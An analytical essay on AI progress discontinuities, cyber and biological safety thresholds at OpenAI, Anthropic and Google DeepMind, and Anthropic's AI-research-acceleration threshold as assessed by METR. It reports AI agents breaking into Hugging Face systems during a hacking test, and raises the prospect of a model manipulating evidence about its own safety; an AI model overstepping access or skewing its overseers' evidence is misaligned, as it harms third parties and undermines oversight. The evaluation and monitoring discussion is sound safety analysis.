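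The broadest systematic search for such jumps, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), examined 38 trends across technology, from the length of bridges to the power of explosives. Twenty of those trends jumped at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend at least once. The researchers found 88 such jumps but judged only 20 to be clear breaks. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

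Even these figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. On average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were clear jumps of more than a century's worth of progress.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no such jump in the error rate or in two other ways of plotting it. The ratings of the best chess programs on a standard list also had no such jump between 1984 and 2018. A computer beat the world champion during that period, so an event that people remember as sudden can happen while progress is steady.

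*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) shows that another measure could sometimes have given warning of a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919, when their range became long enough. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A chart of Atlantic crossings up to then showed only ships, just as a chart of the best Go programs in 2014 left out the new neural networks.

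Some records are low because nobody has tried hard to beat them. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in 1918, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. The MATH record was low in early 2022 partly for a similar reason.

Arguments that something is impossible in principle have failed outside AI too. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin (30°C above absolute zero), but in 1987 researchers found one that worked at over 90 kelvin.

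Benchmarks on which AI improves slowly get less attention than those that fall suddenly. Forecasters overestimated progress on images altered to fool a program, and later on software repairs in 2025. Neural networks still predict the shapes of RNA no better than older methods. Just over half of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had not saturated. On FrontierMath Erdős, the best system solved 3% of the open problems in a year when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

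### Epoch AI's test on its own work

High benchmark scores do not guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Staff graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the expected standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

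These results come from one organisation's work, so they may not carry over to other jobs. But the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is good evidence that the benchmarks don't measure something that matters at work.

"None met the standard" also reduces a graded score to pass or fail. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so it may already be close to the standard on some tasks. If so, a modest improvement could take it from passing none of them to passing several.

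## Cyber and biological thresholds when tests can no longer rule danger out

The gap that Epoch AI found between benchmark scores and real work also complicates safety testing. A model that excels at hacking exercises may still fail against a defended network. Developers still have to decide whether to add safeguards, and since May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have added them several times without proof that a model was dangerous.

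### The thresholds in force

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table paraphrases their cyber thresholds and adds their biological and chemical ones. A "zero-day" is a security flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Company and version | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
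|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1: gives people with basic technical training significant help in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | None |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High: meaningfully helps a novice cause severe harm. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
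| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its latest policy on 2 December, and OpenAI applied the same definition of Critical cyber ability in September.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger, but Anthropic had not decided on a threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but it has published no threshold at which it commits to adding safeguards.

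Version 3.0 also loosened the link between thresholds and actions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

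OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while DeepMind defines its by how much harm would result. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold. Applying DeepMind's definition requires an estimate of harm with and without the model. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

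They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is so wide that even an extra $50 billion would be hard to detect. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

### What a rule-out test can show

Harmless models can pass a rule-out test too, so the meaning of a pass depends on how many of them do. Let d be the chance that a model is dangerous, as judged before the test, and q the share of harmless models that pass. If every dangerous model passes, then:

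chance of danger after a pass = d / (d + (1 − d) × q)

Suppose d, the chance that a model is dangerous before testing, is 10%. A pass raises that chance to 36% if only 20% of harmless models pass, but to 10.5% if 95% of them do. A failure brings it down to zero in both cases, but new models stop failing once the test is saturated. Testers can then no longer use the test to rule danger out, and they learn almost nothing from a pass.

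Even a failed test is reassuring only if testers have drawn out the model's full ability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 declined to answer fully 30% of the time, which lowered its score. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Some biology tests approached saturation within months. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by experts with internet access. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, predicted that arguments from inability, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm, would fail within a year.

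Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI systems, told Transformer that developers would instead need to show that their safeguards prevent a capable model from doing harm. That requires testing the safeguards, for example by having people try to get past them, and Chan thought the field was not at all ready.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe, even if there was no proof that it was dangerous.

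In May 2025 Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, though a good plan is still a long way from a working weapon.

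Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. They include programs called classifiers, which screen conversations for weapons-related content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, although its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that the model appeared riskier than earlier ones on certain safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that one OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging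 others for expert review.

OpenAI kept later models at High, although they did not pass every biology test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for several models alongside scores from human experts:

| Test | Expert score | Models' results, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on problems in virology experiments | 22.1% (median) | All above |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | All below |
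| 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | GPT-5.3-Codex similar to two earlier models |

The models' failure to match experts on published procedures did not rule out the danger, because a model can help a novice without matching an expert. Even a test that is far from saturated can rule out a threat only if it measures something the threat requires, at the level required.

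### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High cyber rating

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit security flaws to reach a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's score on a set of these challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Forecasters also underestimated progress on the hacking benchmark Cybench that year. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach its High cyber level, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first to do so.

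OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level challenges, with 12 attempts at each | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Break into web applications through real flaws, scored on single attempts | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex |
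| Cyber Range | Carry out a full attack on a simulated network | Passed, with some scenarios unsolved |

A model that solves a challenge 20% of the time has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. Counting any success in 12 attempts measures what the model can do at its best, whereas CVE-Bench measures how reliable it is. An attack that needs many attempts costs more to run and is easier to detect.

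Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. OpenAI calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because the exercises are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High ability but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was firmer, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

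Judging by the scores, the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor looks small. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for High, and it uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. It ran 34 tasks three times each, so the rise from 87% to 90% is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. Cyber Range may have had more influence on OpenAI's decision.

In an outside test, the security company Irregular also judged GPT-5.3-Codex broadly similar to GPT-5.2. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on short network security tasks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on avoiding detection, but consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent over several stages of an attack. Irregular described the High rating as a conservative choice. That is fair, but it also means that GPT-5.2 may have been close enough to deserve the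 same caution.

### Astra and direct evidence of danger

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out cyber ability at its next threshold, Critical, in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control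 of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Producing a working attack is much stronger evidence than passing a rule-out test, because it demonstrates the ability directly. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, since the definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems and OpenAI described only a few. But this time it concluded that the model met the threshold, whereas before it had said only that it could not rule this out.

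Direct tests carry risks of their own, and testers have to contain a cyber test more carefully the closer it comes to a real attack. During an earlier hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the AI hosting site. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen security.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past Astra's refusals. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and account monitoring as further layers of protection.

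### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2, its upper biological threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that was close to a threshold needed stronger safeguards. That standard would probably have required them for Mythos 5 under CB-2, since it is hard to describe a model as far from a threshold when its developer is unsure whether the model has crossed it. Under the current policy, Anthropic reports whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic's plan for CB-2 is largely to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much more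 demanding and includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model.

Anthropic has slowed down over cyber risk without a threshold that required it to. In November 2026 it delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders have no published standard for judging when the delay should end.

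### Models with open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their safeguards after a release because their models run on servers they control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. Once people have downloaded the weights, no one can recall every copy, and users can remove the safety training or run the model without monitoring. They can also train it further on material about cyberattacks, usually for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

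Anterola and colleagues represent this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's servers. Suppose such a model would add $100 million of harm a year. If limiting it to vetted customers halves the exposure, the harm falls to $50 million, and if publishing the weights triples the exposure, the harm rises to $300 million. A developer with a closed model can lower the factor later if it discovers a problem.

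A model's abilities can also jump after its release. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when other developers built a better harness, with no change to the model. If someone builds a harness that similarly improves an open model's hacking, its developer cannot respond by restricting access to the model. A safety margin for open weights therefore has to cover future harnesses and training methods as well as those available at release.

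Two arguments favor publishing anyway. Defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own systems, and attackers may already have other tools that are nearly as good. But both arguments depend on what else is available at the time, and publishing can't be undone.

### Precaution or judgement

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. It considered this a good example of precaution. Even if a model has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, safeguards are worth having as long as the harm they would prevent is more than ten times the burden they impose. Waiting for proof could mean adding safeguards only after an attack. What happened with Astra supports acting early, because direct evidence confirmed OpenAI's suspicion in less than a month.

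Critics can reply that the companies were no longer following test results. The companies chose the tests, decided what counted as passing and interpreted the results. OpenAI classified GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differently, though their scores were nearly the same on two of three tests. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 while admitting that the call was unclear. A company under commercial pressure could make such judgements less carefully, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

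Activating a safeguard also does not guarantee that it works everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, which probably limited the danger, but the gap had existed since Anthropic first introduced the safeguards.

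The favourable verdict fits the 2025 decisions best. Both companies had safeguards ready that they could apply without stopping a release, and they chose to apply them when the evidence was uncertain. The verdict fits Anthropic's decision on CB-2 less well, because the company faced similar uncertainty and decided the other way.

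## Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI research

Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 concerned what one model could do. The company also has a threshold for how fast its models are improving overall, and in November 2026 it announced that this threshold had been met. The threshold is meant to detect a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems. Anthropic argues that such a loop could cause many other dangers very quickly, including new weapons. A company that waited for each danger to appear in a test might then have little time to respond.

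Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it in April and July 2026. In its notes on the July change, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Under version 3.4 of the policy, one of the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold is to have models that could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost.

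The other way to meet the threshold depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automated research, rather than more staff or computation, must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling. Still faster progress must also seem likely if the trend continues.

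Doubling here means two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in effective compute. If computation and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold:

pace = ln(growth this year) / ln(growth in a baseline year)

Growth of 81-fold gives a pace of 2, while 18-fold growth gives only about 1.3.

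The July rewording settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If computing power grew more slowly just as AI tools made researchers faster, and the overall pace of progress stayed the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. That makes sense for a threshold aimed at a runaway loop, but it also means the company could hand much of its research over to AI without meeting the threshold, as long as total progress did not speed up and the models could not replace the whole staff.

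### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic changed its public position within three months, mostly in documents for a planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
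| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to spot an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, going by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

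The last two entries are compatible, although they look contradictory. The system card covers one model, which Anthropic said did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The determination of 10 November covers the company's rate of progress and explicitly does not rely on observations of current models. In the same amendment, Anthropic removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

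Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. As of 12 November, the latest dated entry on the policy page was still the August risk report, so someone who followed only the safety pages would have missed the news.

The public version of the August report gave the figure as "less than" two and left out Anthropic's uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two.

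### What METR could examine

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

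Anthropic showed the evaluators scores for models it had not released. It also told them when each model became available to most employees, which matters because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published text. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

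### The 1.9-fold estimate

METR's published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. The measurement compares the index's rise since October 2025 with its rise from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
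| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

A year of progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace would put Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend, by the measure used for the six benchmark cases. AI Impacts would not report a jump that small, so a threshold on pace can detect a change that a search for famous discontinuities would miss.

Brinsa explains that the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. Changing an assumption about the distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well.

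The 1.4 figure is harder to dismiss because it is based on more models. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide to its pace. These explanations have opposite implications, and the published data are not enough to choose between them.

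The earlier period was already fast. Epoch AI fitted several curves to data from 2023 onward and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. On three of four measures, progress had sped up, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions. On Epoch's index, the change came in about April 2024, close to the start of METR's baseline. If the two indexes are comparable, Anthropic's models are now improving nearly four times as fast as the best models did before reasoning models arrived.

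Scores on well-defined tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding what to try next after an experiment gives a clear answer. Epoch found recent models weak at this when it tested them on its own work.

### How much of it is AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It thought AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the baseline. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

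The policy requires only that AI plausibly be a substantial cause, and a share far below 80% would probably satisfy that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which bears on the requirement that the trend seem likely to speed up further. So the main dispute is over whether the pace has doubled.

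Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both computation and better methods, and that researchers do not speed up the growth of computation. In Anthropic's example, if computation still grows threefold in a year, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold growth, which would take three years at the old rate.

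Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

speed of progress in methods = √(labour × computation for experiments)

With no extra computation for experiments, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

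The square root is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Tripling the speed takes about five times the labour if labour matters twice as much as experiments, and 27 times if it matters half as much.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Both numbers are near Cotra's estimate, but neither measures how much faster useful research gets done.

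### Had Anthropic crossed the line by July?

METR also assessed the August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning.

METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied a pace of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of baseline progress, far too little to measure with this index. "Less than a factor of 2" was true of the estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested.

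Still, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from METR's October findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it by the time the findings came out.

Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline, which is the fastest extended pace Anthropic saw without significant help from AI. If people rather than AI produced most of the acceleration of late 2025, and the faster pace lasted for three generations of models, that pace could itself count as the baseline. Anthropic would then need to double it, and 1.9 times the older rate would fall well short. On the looser reading, where the baseline is the period before October 2025, 1.9 is as close to the threshold as the data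 can show.

The future pace is even less certain. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about self-improving AI, but allows that bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. One change of pace gives forecasters only two slopes, too few to show whether the acceleration will compound, just as the ARC-AGI-3 record gave only two scores. After the change in 2024, a straight line fitted the data well, which suggests that progress can speed up and then hold steady at the faster rate. But AI seems to be driving the current change in a way it did not drive the earlier one, so the precedent is only weak evidence that the pace will steady again.

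### Why the evidence arrives late

A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished, because staff must have the ideas, run the experiments and train the model before anyone can score it. Evaluators then need several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good result. METR found that newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, but outsiders could not have seen those models.

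Averaging over a year adds to the delay. Suppose the pace rises steadily from the baseline to three times the baseline over a year. The average for that year is twice the baseline, so a company that waited for a full year's average to double would announce the crossing at the end of the year. Its models would then be improving at three times the old rate, and the pace would have passed double the baseline six months earlier.

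This is the case for letting Anthropic act on its forecasts. A company that measures about 1.9, sees no bottleneck and knows what its unreleased models can do has good reason to expect two. In the example above, a correct forecast could save six months, which would help if the safeguards take that long to build.

The drawback is that almost nobody can check the forecast. METR lists predictions for future models among the material it could not publish. In the November filing, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to be, or when. Outsiders who doubt the 1.9 can dispute the index and the choice of baseline, but there are no published numbers for the determination that they could dispute.

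Anthropic's incentives do not settle the matter either. A company can face legal claims over misleading statements in a prospectus, which is some reason to take the determination seriously. But investors may like to hear that a company's progress is speeding up, so admitting this risk is less damaging than admitting most others.

The forecast could still be checked later. METR has seen at least some of the predictions and could compare them with the models when those arrive. But METR would have to publish the comparison, and Anthropic would presumably again have the right to redact it.

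### What follows from crossing it

Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It warned in the filing that parts of its work could become hard for any group of people to understand and control, and the logging should reduce that danger. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal effort to break its safeguards that works better than its public bounty programme.

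Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold go much further. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also treat analyses produced by AI systems with great suspicion, since a model that does much of the safety research could manipulate the evidence about itself.

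Anthropic has committed to delay development only in certain circumstances. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence would be hard to get when several companies are close behind one another. Anthropic has also promised to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

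The policy also requires an outside review whenever a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models and placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet. Anthropic's plans for the threshold include outside review anyway, and METR had already reviewed the August report without waiting for a model to cross it.

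Most of these measures do not stop research, so a false alarm would do Anthropic fairly little harm, and it is reasonable to act on an uncertain forecast. If crossing the threshold meant halting development, the company would have a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence, and the public would need much better ways to check whether it was waiting too long.

### A common floor and a single sharp jump

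Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could audit. Their procedure is to choose a measure of AI progress, establish its baseline trend, and determine whether a model breaks that trend. They base their threshold for cyberattacks on expected harm, but not this one, because faster research has no single path to harm and could worsen many risks at once, such as the concentration of power or the loss of human control. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

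Two auditors with the same data should reach nearly the same answer, which is the advantage over Anthropic's approach. But someone still has to choose how large a break must be, and how long it must last, to count. These choices determine what happens when progress comes in a single leap.

Take a floor of five times the baseline pace for three months. Suppose a developer makes one sudden jump worth J months of baseline progress and otherwise improves at the normal rate. Averaged over a window of w months, its pace is:

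pace = (J + w) / w

| Progress | Average pace over 3 months | Average pace over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Jump worth 6 months | 3 | 1.5 |
| Jump worth 12 months | 5 | 2 |
| Jump worth 24 months | 9 | 3 |
| Steady doubling, no jump | 2 | 2 |
| Steady fourfold pace, no jump | 4 | 4 |

On this reading, a jump worth a year of progress is just enough to reach the fivefold floor and to double the pace over a year, as in Anthropic's test. The two thresholds treat gradual acceleration differently. A developer improving at four times the baseline rate would never reach the fivefold floor, but it would easily pass Anthropic's threshold.

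If the developer instead has to hold the fivefold pace in each of the three months, no single jump can meet the requirement, however large. A jump equal to two years of progress would give a pace of 25 in the first month and 1 in each of the next two. An auditor would record no sustained acceleration, even though the models had moved two years ahead.

A short window can also raise false alarms. If a developer releases nothing for 15 months and then publishes a model exactly on the old trend, all 15 months of progress fall into one three-month window, and the pace appears to be five times the old trend. Dating models by when employees first used them, as METR did, would avoid much of this problem, but auditors would need access to the company's records.

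Anthropic's test has a different weakness. A leap that came entirely from a human discovery might meet the numerical requirement but not the requirement that AI be a plausible cause. Excluding such a leap is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect AI speeding up its own development, but the new model could be just as dangerous. The thresholds for biological weapons, or tests of hacking ability, would have to detect that danger.

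## How safety frameworks can allow for sudden jumps

A threshold based on the pace of progress can miss a single sudden jump, and tests for specific dangers catch a jump only if developers run them in time. Developers can test often and set the trigger well below the dangerous level to leave room for capabilities to grow between tests. Anthropic's first safety policy included both measures and set a number for each.

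### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while still needing six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next tests and still need 1.5 times as much to reach that level.

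New tools can improve a model without further training, so Anthropic also tested its models every three months. It counted what a model could do after extra work costing up to 1% as much as the original training, because someone who stole the model could do that work too.

If the tests gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. If the warning was a false alarm, staff would write better tests and update the policy before training resumed.

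This buffer could absorb steady growth but not a powerful new technique. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most techniques for improving a finished model were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. If a model were a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, a new technique worth a factor of five would put it at more than three times that level. The 1% rule covered only the techniques that Anthropic already knew about.

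In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further research might change a model's results, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Both reasons are fair, but the changes left Anthropic with less frequent tests and no fixed margin two months before OpenAI announced o3.

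Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or sabotage. These rules let outsiders see a jump sooner, but they do not create a safety margin before it happens.

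### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the margin to the testing schedule. For each critical level of ability, the company sets a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company does not publish a general figure for the gap between the two levels. It can test more often or move the threshold if the rate of progress makes the gap look too small.

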